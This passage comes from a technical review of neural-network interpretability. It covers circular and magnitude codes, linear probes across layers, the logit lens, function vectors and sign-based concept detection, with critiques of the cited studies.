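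They also tested whether positions between days on the circle represent anything, such as the time of day. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy", which don't mention a time, moved it about as far. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction off the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So the model does use a direction for the time of day, but that direction is nearly perpendicular to the circle.

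When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation still stayed near the line from the centre to one of them. An equal sum of the vectors for Monday and Tuesday would have pointed between the two. The activation moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain, and was 21–27% closer when both days were equally likely.

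One could therefore also describe the circle as seven one-dimensional concepts that share a plane, like the five that form a pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. The distance from the centre would then represent how strongly the day is present. This reading would keep the idea of one direction per concept, but it would treat "Monday" and "Tuesday" as separate concepts rather than values of one. Gupta and colleagues are cautious about their evidence because the steps became weaker when they ignored the scores for the names of days, and because a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete.

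The calendar order may come from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The main patterns in a table of co-occurrences with this symmetry are sines and cosines, so a model that compresses the table will place the months on a circle. They prove this for word embeddings and report that larger language models match the predictions. The circle still appears without the sentences that mention two months together, because other words carry the same information (snow and beaches, for example, occur with different months). A model could therefore learn the circle without needing it for arithmetic, which would explain why GPT-2 has one but fails at the arithmetic questions.

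A position in space is a better candidate for a continuous curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a network trained to predict the next image of a simulated car on a hill. The network represented the car's position along a curve. Moving the activation along this curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted image, while moving it in a straight line between the same points produced garbled images or made the car jump. Goodfire researchers also worked on the studies of month arithmetic and curved steering.

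Curves also make the output of sparse autoencoders harder to interpret. In a language model, Goodfire found a surface that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". An autoencoder split it into 23 directions, and none of their automatic labels, which included words beginning with "Hor" and the names of parties in legal opinions, was about rhyme.

### A code made of magnitudes

In the examples so far, different values of a concept have vectors that point in different directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a code that uses the vector's length instead (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update a single vector after each token, to read a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 possible tokens, and then repeat it. That one vector has to hold the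 whole sequence by the time the network starts repeating it.

Suppose the sequence is "c, a, b" and each token has its own vector v. A simplified version of the code is

> h = 1·v_c + 0.1·v_a + 0.01·v_b

The largest part is v_c, so the network outputs "c". It then receives "c" as input and subtracts v_c, which leaves the part for "a" as the largest. Repeating this removes the tokens one by one. If each magnitude is a fixed fraction of the one before, that fraction must be below one half so that each token outweighs all the later ones combined.

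No linear probe can tell whether the second token is "c". The probe would have to give "a, c" a higher score than both "a, a" and "c, a". If it responds to v_a with w_a and to v_c with w_c, these conditions are

> w_a + 0.1·w_c > 1.1·w_a, so w_c > w_a
>
> w_a + 0.1·w_c > w_c + 0.1·w_a, so w_a > w_c

and they contradict each other.

Csordás and colleagues tested which code the networks used by changing tokens in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then output the changed sequence. Their linear interventions assumed that each position, or each pair of neighbouring tokens, has its own subspace. The magnitude intervention instead added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position.

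| Size of the vector | Linear, one position | Linear, pairs of tokens | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only networks of the two smallest sizes relied on magnitudes alone, and the linear account partly works at size 128. The magnitude intervention also works in the largest networks, which clearly have linear subspaces, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses the magnitude code. Probes provide further evidence at size 64, where a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences, an ordinary nonlinear probe recovered 4%, and a probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97%.

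A control experiment suggests that neither scarce memory nor recurrence is enough to explain this kind of storage. Memory is scarce because the network must distinguish 270 combinations of 30 tokens and nine positions. Csordás and colleagues trained the same kind of recurrent network, just as small, but did not feed its outputs back to it while it repeated the sequence. It therefore had no output loop to remove each token after use. At size 64, it solved the task perfectly, the linear intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences.

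The magnitude code therefore seems to emerge only when a network has little memory and receives its own outputs as inputs. The study included no feedforward networks, so it cannot show whether recurrence inside the network is also necessary. Transformers that write text also receive their own outputs as inputs, and Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could emerge in them, but they did not test this. The code is useful only for recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, because the outer layers hide the inner ones.

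### A direction that changes with training

A concept can have a single direction in a model, and further training can change that direction. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that one direction separates questions that need reasoning from those that need memory. A later training method, DiRL, keeps such a direction fixed while the model learns. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested both ideas in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024-dimensional activations, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions with similar length distributions.

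The difference between the two groups' average activations separated new examples with 99.75% accuracy, the same as a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. However, a classifier given only which words each question contained reached 96%. The direction may therefore reflect mathematical vocabulary instead of reasoning, and Nabi did not intervene on the direction to test whether the model uses it.

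Nabi then compared this model with a public version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A new probe still separated the groups almost perfectly, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The two were still related, since random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The old direction might still separate the groups, because 45% of the distance between their averages remains when measured along it. The result is a reason to check a direction again after further training, but it is not evidence against linear codes, because a claim about a linear representation is about a particular model.

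### Which claims the counterexamples refute

A common objection is that the circle still lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call the days nonlinear only in the sense that one dimension is not enough. Olah's definition allows several dimensions, so their disagreement with him is mostly about the word "linear". Saying that the days lie in some linear subspace is still uninformative unless the number of dimensions is given, because any seven points fit into a flat six-dimensional space. The more informative result is that changing two dimensions is enough to change the model's answer.

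The counterexamples affect different parts of the hypothesis:

| Code | One direction for the whole concept? | Can linear readouts recover it? | Is the activation a sum of vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of days | No | Yes, with two readouts | Yes, if a part may have two dimensions |
| Spiral of numbers | No | Yes, including the number itself | Yes, if a part may have several dimensions |
| Magnitudes | No, positions share directions | No | Yes, in the simplified version |

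A linear probe can identify any single day, because a straight line can separate that corner of a heptagon from the others. The magnitude code is the most serious counterexample, because linear readouts fail on it entirely. Its simplified version is still a sum, though, in which "c in second place" has the fixed vector 0.1·v_c. The code is an example, from a trained network, of the gap that Garg and colleagues describe between storing concepts linearly and decoding them linearly. It also violates Olah's condition on scaling, because a longer vector means an earlier position and not a stronger concept.

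All three codes are evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis but not against the weak one. They reveal little about how common such codes are. Lee and colleagues list six papers with counterexamples and eleven with supporting examples, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most methods for intervening on activations can find only linear codes. Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional concepts and found few they could interpret, but they could not tell whether such concepts are rare or their method missed them.

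## Which layers concepts are usually found in

A network's code for a concept can be clear in one layer and absent in another, so researchers often measure at every layer. They fit a probe for sentiment, say, on the activations after layer 1, test it on new texts, and repeat this with the same texts for layer 2, layer 3 and so on. The resulting curve of scores against depth is a layer profile. Suppose a language model with 24 layers has this one:

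| Layer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 71% | 84% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 88% |

Accuracy in reading sentiment peaks at layer 14, 58% of the way through the network, but the exact position of the peak is uncertain. With 500 test texts, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the data hardly distinguish layers 10, 14 and 18. The layer where sentiment first appears depends on the threshold, since accuracy passes 80% by layer 6 but 90% only by layer 10. Accuracy declines after layer 18, though sentiment is still easy to read at the end.

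### Class labels in image networks

An early study of this kind, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), found that probes were most accurate at the end of the network rather than in the middle. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate probe for the class after each of the 16 blocks of layers in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%.

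Later probes took more numbers as input because the blocks get wider. Alain and Bengio averaged each block's output over the picture, which left 256 numbers in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all had 1,024 numbers, so width doesn't fully explain the fall in error across the network.

The improvement comes from layers turning existing information into a form that a linear readout can use. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so that output cannot contain more information about the class than the previous one. Alain and Bengio illustrate the importance of form by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same picture as a table of computer codes. The codes contain at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from them.

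Training pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable, because its last layer is a linear classifier for the same labels. But the loss acts directly only on that layer, and Alain and Bengio were surprised by how regularly separability improved across the earlier layers. Some of the improvement may not need training. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

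### Language models and the middle layers

Language models are trained to predict the next word, but researchers usually look for other concepts, which have different profiles across the layers. Lee and colleagues review two studies, by Turner and colleagues (2023) and Tigges and colleagues (2024), in which probes and steering vectors for sentiment and toxicity worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the middle layers were also best for reading and changing liberal or conservative outlook in three models with 7 billion parameters. These results fit Agarwal and colleagues' finding of a best depth of 54% for truthfulness, sycophancy and several other traits.

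Not all of these profiles have a peak. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places and dates level off about halfway through LLaMA 2.

Different concepts are also found at different depths within the same network. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined a 12-layer transformer version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. For each layer, they measured what share of the words in categories such as colours and activities matched the layer's activations. Words for colours and textures matched best in layers 2–5, and words for objects and activities in layers 9–12. The pattern was similar across eight sets of pictures.

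These figures come from matching words, not from probes, so a fall in the curve for colours does not show that the network no longer represents colours. For example, layer 10 might match "car" better than "red" even if a probe could still detect from that layer that the car is red.

The choice of readout can also favour the last layer. In another experiment, Meza De la Jara and colleagues used single layers of seven image models to detect pictures from outside a known set of categories. Most models did best at or near the last layer, but the researchers reused each model's final readout at every depth without refitting it, which puts earlier layers at a disadvantage. Earlier layers were still useful in CLIP, where averaging the scores from a few selected layers reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures misclassified as familiar from an average of 42% to 31% across four datasets.

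### Where the score rises fastest

The peak is not the only way to summarise a profile. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for the layer where the average probe score of texts with a concept rises most in a single step, which they call the "belief point". They studied toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and whether a question requires several steps of reasoning. These are the belief points for two of the concepts in two small language models:

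| Model | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Layer 22 (85%) | Layer 14 (54%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Layer 14 (88%) | Layer 1 (6%) |

In Gemma, the sentiment score also rose late. The reasoning score fell below its starting level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15.

Only truthfulness in Gemma fits the usual finding that concepts are in the middle layers. A concept with a late belief point can still first appear in an early layer. Palit and colleagues found two features in Gemma's first layer that explained much of the toxicity score. One responded to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to strong expletives and slurs.

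A jump in the score may not mean that the concept is easier to read. The score is the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, so doubling the length of every activation would double the score without separating the two groups any better. The average toxicity score at the belief point was 102.5 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama, so the scale clearly differs between the models. The belief point for truthfulness in Llama is especially doubtful, because the average score there was only 0.11 and didn't change when the researchers disabled the features that contributed to truthfulness but not to the next word.

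Palit and colleagues also traced which features in earlier layers contribute to the score at each layer. Starting somewhere between layers 8 and 12, the feature sets for neighbouring layers overlapped by about 90%. They take this as evidence that the computation behind a concept forms early and then persists. However, much of the overlap may be automatic. If the set for one layer draws equally on ten earlier layers, and the set for the layer before it draws on nine of the same layers, the two overlap by 90% even if the computation has not stabilised.

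### Concepts with several peaks

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tried to measure the whole range of layers over which a concept forms. The study covers 35 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, order in time, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts and took the activation at the last token in every layer. The measure of separation at layer *l* was

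> S(l) = |m_A − m_B| / √( (V_A + V_B)/2 )

where m_A and m_B are the average activations of the two groups of texts and V_A and V_B are their total variances. This is the square root of twice the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used to predict steerability. It is not the same as a probe's accuracy. If one entry of the activation varies enormously for reasons unrelated to the concept, S is small, but a probe can ignore that entry and still separate the groups perfectly.

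For a curve with a single peak, Henry defines the entry as the first layer where S starts to rise at more than half its maximum rate for at least two layers, and the exit as the layer where S starts to fall for at least two layers. Many curves had more than one peak, so Henry divided them at the low points between peaks. In OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, causation had peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23 (3%, 12% and 72% of the way through), so reporting only the best layer would leave out two of them.

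Each model averaged 2.2 segments per concept, but this number depends on the minimum height set for a peak. In GPT-2 XL, lowering that minimum from 10% to 0.5% of the highest separation raised the total for the seven concepts from 7 to 10. The main peak in that model was 27% of the way through the layers for negation, 94% for credibility, and between 44% and 52% for the other five concepts.

The directions at a concept's early and late peaks also differed, with average cosines of 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept. Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two are related, but a probe from one peak would work poorly at the other. Henry leaves open whether they are separate codes or one direction that turns gradually from layer to layer.

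Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis and confirmed none of them:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Removing a concept's direction works best in the middle of its range | Not supported |
| Concepts form in the same relative order in different models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts form over more layers | Too few concepts to test |
| Late decline is greater for concepts whose words are close together in the model's output vocabulary | Not testable, because it assumed one peak |
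| Directions in different models match best at corresponding depths | Postponed |
| Early peaks reflect individual words and late peaks combinations of words | Not supported |
| The number of peaks depends on architecture and not on size | Undecided |

The prediction about order matters most for comparisons between models. Henry compared each model's order with the average order using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The median over 29 models was 0.05. Seven concepts make 21 pairs, so a correlation of 0.05 means that 11 pairs were in the expected order and 10 in the opposite order. The first version of the study reported a median of 0.47, but Henry could not reproduce that result and withdrew it.

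This result also depends on which peak represents a concept. Henry chose the peak with the highest combined score for prominence, width and how far the activations varied along a single direction. Choosing the tallest peak instead raises the median to 0.43, or 15 pairs against 6. A companion study of 17 concepts used the tallest peak and found a median of 0.40. Average depths in that study ranged from 21% for specificity to 81% for exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system). Concepts may have a typical order, but a single model can depart from it considerably.

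Henry tested whether early peaks reflect individual words by comparing the concept directions with the token vectors of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility. The cosines were about 0.02 at both early and late peaks. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that the early direction points towards the vectors of particular words. The early layers could still detect those words and write the result along a different direction.

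### Explanations for the peak in the middle

The softmax theorems concern the last layer, but the clearest linear codes are in the middle layers, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. They add that studies have found nonlinear codes most often in the last layer. However, one of their three examples is the spiral for numbers, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced through the middle layers of GPT-J. The evidence that linear codes are clearest in the middle is stronger than the evidence that nonlinear ones appear at the end.

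Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different concepts. The theorems cover concepts that distinguish possible next words, such as gender in "king" and "queen", while the experiments mostly cover properties of the text so far, such as whether a review is positive. The theorems do not imply that a model must keep such a property readable after it has chosen the next word, or that linear structure must be clearer in the last layer than in earlier layers. The steady improvement across layers that Alain and Bengio found fits this explanation, since they probed for exactly what the network had to output. A direct test would follow one concept through all the layers of a language model, both in text where the concept decides the next word and in text where it does not.

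A related explanation is that the last layers prioritise predicting the next word over preserving other information. After "The film was a complete waste of", the model has to predict "time". The negative sentiment helps with that prediction, but the last activation only has to favour "time" over other words. It may therefore keep less of the sentiment or mix it with information about the next word.

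Henry's prediction about late decline was meant to test this explanation, but it assumed that each concept has only one peak. In a later analysis of 26 models, the decline after a concept's last peak was only weakly related to how closely its words cluster in the output vocabulary (a correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variation). In a larger set of 28 models, separation fell more when more layers followed the last peak, with a correlation of about 0.27 in magnitude. Simple drift after the peak would produce the same pattern, so this result is little evidence for this explanation in particular.

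Palit and colleagues provide indirect evidence, because they did not test whether preparing the next word makes toxicity harder to read in the final layers. In Gemma, they disabled the features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the next word. This lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and did not change the predicted word in any of the prompts. Disabling the features that contributed only to the next word changed the word every time and barely affected the score. Disabling the features that contributed to both lowered the score to 36.5 and changed the word in 38% of cases. The model can therefore compute toxicity partly separately from its choice of word. However, the researchers had sorted the features by which of the two results they contributed to, so some separation was to be expected.

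Skean and colleagues (2025) offer another account, drawing on information theory, the geometry of the activations and their stability. According to Lee and colleagues, this account explains why intermediate layers often provide better embeddings than the last layer, but not why *linear* codes are clearer there. An embedding can be better because it contains more useful information, even if no single direction separates a given concept.

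Steering has a further reason to work poorly at the end. In the softmax formula, adding λ·s to the last activation multiplies the odds of word y against word z by

> exp( λ·s·( g(y) − g(z) ) )

where g(y) and g(z) are the vectors for the two words. Apart from the rescaling that many models apply just before this step, the factor is the same in every context. A vector for positive sentiment can therefore make "wonderful" more likely than "dreadful", but no layer remains in which the model could work out what a positive review of this particular film would say next. Adding the vector earlier leaves more layers to respond, though if it is too early, the model may not yet represent the concept in that form. This trade-off could give steering a peak in the middle even if a probe worked equally well in all the later layers.

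### Choices that push results towards the middle

Some of the pattern may come from how researchers measure and report it. Lee and colleagues sort results into three categories: the first lookup of token vectors, the last layer, and "intermediate" for everything in between. In a model with 32 layers, 31 of the 33 possible positions are intermediate, so a position chosen at random would fall into this category 94% of the time. Findings that give an exact depth, such as Agarwal and colleagues' 54%, are therefore more informative.

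Studies that measure only a few layers can also miss a peak near either end. Measuring every layer doesn't always prevent this. The standard peak-finding routine in Henry's software counts a layer as a peak only if the layers on both sides are lower. Unless the rest of the code corrects for this, the software will report a small bump in the middle of a curve as the peak, even if the curve is still rising at the last layer.

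The layer where a concept appears also depends on which token is read. Many studies read the activation only at the last token of a text. In GPT-J's addition problems, for example, this would suggest that the numbers appear a third to halfway through the model, because attention copies them to the last token there. Each number is readable at its own token much earlier. The best token to read can also differ between concepts in the same prompt. Henry cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the text that follows it.

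The choice of texts can also move the peak. If every negative review contains a word like "dreadful", a probe can succeed in the first few layers. Removing such clues usually moves the peak later, because the network then has to combine several words. Henry's texts all came from one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the companion study repeated the measurements on four models with texts from 14 different generators, the types of concept stayed in broadly the same order, but the peaks of individual concepts moved by a median of about 9 percentage points of depth.

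Summarising a profile by a single peak can also wrongly suggest that a concept peaks in the middle layers. In OPT-2.7B, causation's two main peaks are at 12% and 72% of the model's depth. Their average is 42%, but the separation is lower between the peaks. Averaging over models has the same effect when a concept peaks early in some and late in others.

Accuracy can peak in the middle layers even when much of the gain comes earlier. In the 24-layer example, accuracy rises by 22 percentage points from layer 2 to the peak, and 13 of those points come by layer 6. Some of that early accuracy may come only from words such as "dreadful".

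## Tests for abstract content in earlier layers

A peak in the middle layers does not mean that earlier layers lack the concept. In one sense they must contain it, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and nothing else. Suppose a probe g reads sentiment from layer 20. Someone who has only the activations of layer 10 can run layers 11 to 20 on them and then apply g. The combination is a very complicated probe, but it reads sentiment from layer 10 exactly as well as g reads it from layer 20. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

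> I(y; h_20) ≤ I(y; h_10)

Here y is the concept, h_10 and h_20 are the activations at all the tokens, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The inequality also explains why a probe can find objects in raw visual signals, as in the earlier example from Ivanova and colleagues. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina".

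The inequality need not hold at a single token, which is all that most probes read, because attention can bring in information from other tokens. In "The train from Lyon arrived in Paris", the vector at "Paris" contains no information about Lyon before the first layer but may contain some afterwards.

Layers can also lose information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from the layer's output in nine image classifiers. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, the decoder recovered almost all of the variation at the start of seven of the networks but only 10% to 40% at the end. These figures are lower bounds, because more flexible decoders often recovered more. How much a layer compresses its input predicted recovery more consistently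 than depth did. A late layer may therefore discard most of the detail in its input, even though Alain and Bengio found that the class of a picture becomes easier to read with depth.

So early layers almost certainly contain the information. We don't yet know whether it is already in a form that the next layers can use, or whether they use it.

### What a nonlinear probe can compute by itself

The phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" show why a more powerful probe does not settle these questions. Suppose an early layer represents two yes-or-no properties along separate directions, where n is 1 if the phrase contains "not" and p is 1 if the adjective is positive. The phrase as a whole is positive when exactly one of n and p is 1, which is called exclusive-or.

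| Phrase | n | p | n + p | Is the phrase positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| not bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Linear probes can recover n and p perfectly. For the sentiment of the phrase, the best linear probe gets three of the four cases right, or 75% if all four are equally common. One such probe classifies the phrase as positive whenever n + p is above 0.5, which is wrong only for "not good". Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, does worse. Because the four cases are symmetric, it sets both weights to zero, and the probe's accuracy is no better than chance.

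A probe with one hidden layer can compute

> ReLU(n + p) − 2·ReLU(n + p − 1)

which is 1 for "good" and "not bad" and 0 for the others, so it is right 100% of the time. But the network has not worked out the sentiment of the phrase at this layer. It has only registered two words, and the probe has combined them.

A random-label control can detect memorising, but it would not reveal that the probe had computed the concept itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. If researchers fit such a probe on some adjectives and test it on others, it will still succeed with the real labels and fail with random ones, because it has learned a rule that also holds for the new adjectives.

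Ivanova and colleagues point out that linear probes can err in the other direction and underestimate what the next layer can use, because most transformations between layers of a language model are nonlinear. In this example, two neurons in the next perceptron could compute the sentiment just as the probe did. One alternative they mention, from Voita and Titov (2020), is to measure how easily a concept can be read, rather than whether it can be, by how complex the mapping from activations to labels has to be.

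Interventions on early layers have a similar problem. Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm a network's performance even if the network only processes parts of speech several layers later. Likewise, erasing n would make a network misjudge "not good" no matter which layer combines the two words.

### Reading answers with the logit lens

A readout with no fitted weights avoids the worry that the probe is doing the work. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's own final step to an intermediate activation. Each token y gets the score

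> norm(h_l)·g(y)

where h_l is the activation at layer l, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step, and g(y) is the vector for y from the softmax formula. If "Paris" has the highest score at layer 20 for the prompt "The capital of France is", the answer is already in the form that the final step needs. A low score is harder to interpret, since the answer could lie along other directions that later layers have yet to convert. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens tries to correct for this by fitting an adjustment for each layer.

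Nadaf (2026) compared both lenses with a nonlinear probe in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a study of function vectors. A function vector is a steering vector for a task, such as naming a country's capital. To compute one, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last token of prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the activations for a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

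The study covered 12 tasks in each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 72 cases in total. For each case, Nadaf checked whether any layer revealed the correct answer when the model processed the prompt without the function vector. The standard was lenient: a lens succeeded if, at its best layer, the answer's first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of the inputs.

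| Simplest readout that found the answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Nonlinear probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

The logit lens typically first passed the 10% mark between layers 22 and 36, in models with 32 or 42 layers, so the 61 cases are not evidence for abstract content in earlier layers.

The nonlinear probe had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Nadaf fitted it on 80% of the inputs for a task, tested it on the rest, and also required it to beat a random-label control by five percentage points. Three of the five cases that no readout could solve involved naming an object's colour. In those three, the probe's top ten guesses included the right colour 82% to 88% of the time, but the control did even better, because ten guesses cover most common colours. So the test could hardly have detected the answer in these cases even if it was there.

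### A capital city at layer 2

The most striking early-layer result comes from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The nonlinear probe read capitals best at layer 2 of 32, where its top ten tokens included the capital's first token for 39.6% of test prompts, compared with 12.5% for the control. The logit lens never exceeded 5.6%. If the model had linked countries to their capitals by layer 2, this would be a strong example of abstract content in an early layer.

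Several things cast doubt on this result. The test set has only 18 of the 90 countries, each in eight wordings, so a score of 39.6% corresponds to about seven countries. Nadaf also picked the best of 16 layers. The best layer was layer 14 in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and layers 22 and 32 in the two versions of Mistral, which also has 32 layers.

The probe also has to learn from scratch which tokens to output. If France is in the test set, "Paris" never occurs as an answer during fitting, so the probe isn't trained to predict it. It can probably succeed only when a capital shares its first token with one in the training set, as San José and San Salvador do. Detecting that a country is in Central America may be enough to get such cases right. This reliance on shared first tokens would also explain why the nonlinear probe found none of the capitals in the base version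 of Gemma 2, while the logit lens found 93%. Gemma has a larger vocabulary and probably splits fewer names into shared pieces.

The probe read the last token of the prompt, which is usually a word such as "is" rather than the country. The result is therefore evidence that some information about the country reaches the end of the prompt within two layers, but only weak evidence that the model has found the capital by then.

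### Function vectors in early layers

Function vectors themselves may be better evidence. When the task was naming a country's capital, the layer where they worked best in the same Llama model averaged 6.5, about 20% of the way through. They also worked almost as well when the prompt was worded differently. A vector from one template gave the right capital 66.5% of the time on that template and 63.2% of the time on others, which ranged from "The capital of France is" to "capital(France) =". This fits the definition of abstract content, since the same vector works across contexts.

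However, every template contains a word that names the task, such as "capital". The vector may therefore carry only a general instruction to answer immediately with a single word, while the prompt supplies the task. One could test this by adding the vector to prompts that don't mention capitals, such as "France:". If the model still answered "Paris", the vector would have to encode the task.

Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than its answer. Fewer than 4% of the 50 tokens that the logit lens scores highest for these vectors are correct answers, even for tasks where steering works more than 90% of the time. If so, it would be natural for early layers to represent the task and late layers the answer.

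The size of the gap between steering and reading is less certain. With the function vector, Llama output the right capital in up to 88% of cases, but the logit lens recovered at most 7.8% of the capitals in any layer of the steered model. At the last layer, the lens is the same as the model's own output step, so the two figures should be closer there. Part of the difference probably comes from scoring, because the steering test accepted the answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens test accepted only one particular first token.

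### Categories in the signs of activations

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) searched every layer for far more concepts. They fed a model each token in its vocabulary on its own and recorded only whether each entry of the activation was positive or negative. When they kept only the signs in the last activation, replacing every entry with +1 or −1, the model retained 56% to 94% of its top-five accuracy in predicting the next token.

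For a concept such as animals, they chose 50 words and scored each entry d of the activation by

> score_d = (1 + |p_in − p_out|)/2

where p_in is the share of the concept's words for which the entry is positive and p_out is the share for the rest of the vocabulary. If an entry is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other tokens, its score is 0.8. They kept entries with a score of at least 0.75 and then rated any word by how many of these entries had the expected sign.

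The researchers tested 175 concepts, including emotions, professions and grammatical categories, in four language models. They could detect 98% to 100% of the concepts at every layer. But the same method worked on the lookup table of token vectors, before any layer had run. AUC is the probability that a random word from the concept gets a higher rating than a random word outside it.

| Model | Concepts found in the lookup table | Concepts found in a later layer | AUC, lookup table | AUC, later layer |
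|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 175 of 175 | 175 of 175 | 0.9996 | 0.9989 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 175 of 175 | 175 of 175 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 |
| Qwen3 32B | 170 of 175 | 175 of 175 | 0.9953 | 0.9992 |
| Mistral 7B | 163 of 171 | 168 of 171 | 0.9984 | 0.9983 |

The later layers add almost nothing in this test. Training had already given "dog" and "cat" similar vectors in the lookup table, and the network only has to pass them on. The categories are real, since the best entry for a random set of 50 words scored only about 0.65, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for actual concepts. Different words share them, so they are also more than the identity of a single word. But they are properties of words in isolation, and a test without context cannot show that a layer has worked anything out from context. The near-perfect AUC is also somewhat inflated, because it was measured on the same words used to select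 the entries.

A second search, without hand-picked words, grouped tokens by the similarity of their signs. It found 81,006 groups in layer 24 of Mistral and 37,327 in its lookup table. In Gemma, the lookup table yielded more groups than the later layer (480,798 against 422,645). A large part of the catalogue evidently exists before the first layer, though the counts do not show how many of these groups a person would recognise as concepts.

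Nalagatla and colleagues also offer causal evidence that concepts appear early. They corrupted the token for the subject of a question, such as "France", and then restored only the signs of that token's original vector in a single layer. In the first 15% of the network, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the right answer's lost probability across eight models. They conclude that the concept is present early. A simpler explanation is that the vector for "France" is still mostly the word's own vector at this depth. Restoring its signs would then restore the word, and later layers could find the answer as usual.

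### Controls for word identity

Word identity is the main confound in tests for abstract content in earlier layers, as it was for the probe that only detected the word "Paris". Different controls remove different parts of this confound.

| Control | Example | Can the lookup table alone pass? |
|---|---|---|
| New words | Fit on "dog" and "horse", test on "otter" | Yes, if related words have similar vectors |
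| Translation | Fit on English text, test on Italian | Partly |
| Ambiguous words | "She rowed to the bank" and "She took her savings to the bank" | No, if the probe reads only "bank" |
| Same words, new order | "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" | No, if the probe reads the sum of the word vectors |

Testing a probe on new words stops it from passing by memorising a list, but it could still pass because the lookup table already places "otter" near other animals. Translation is a stricter test, but it isn't decisive because tokens from different languages can share a code. When Nalagatla and colleagues grouped the neighbours of "France", one group contained both "Paris" and its Italian name, "Parigi". Names that are spelled alike in both languages make the test even easier to pass.

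Ambiguous words give a much cleaner comparison. Before the first layer, "bank" has the same vector whichever of its two senses is meant, so a probe on that token can't beat guessing. Any accuracy above 50% in later layers must come from context. The clue has to come before the word, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones.

Nalagatla and colleagues ran such a test with 40 to 70 cases per model. In 69% to 83% of cases, a word scored higher on a concept in a sentence where it had that meaning than in a sentence where it had its other meaning. This is the best evidence in their study that the signs reflect meaning in context as well as word type. It would support early abstract content if the share of such cases already clearly exceeded 50% in the first third of the network.

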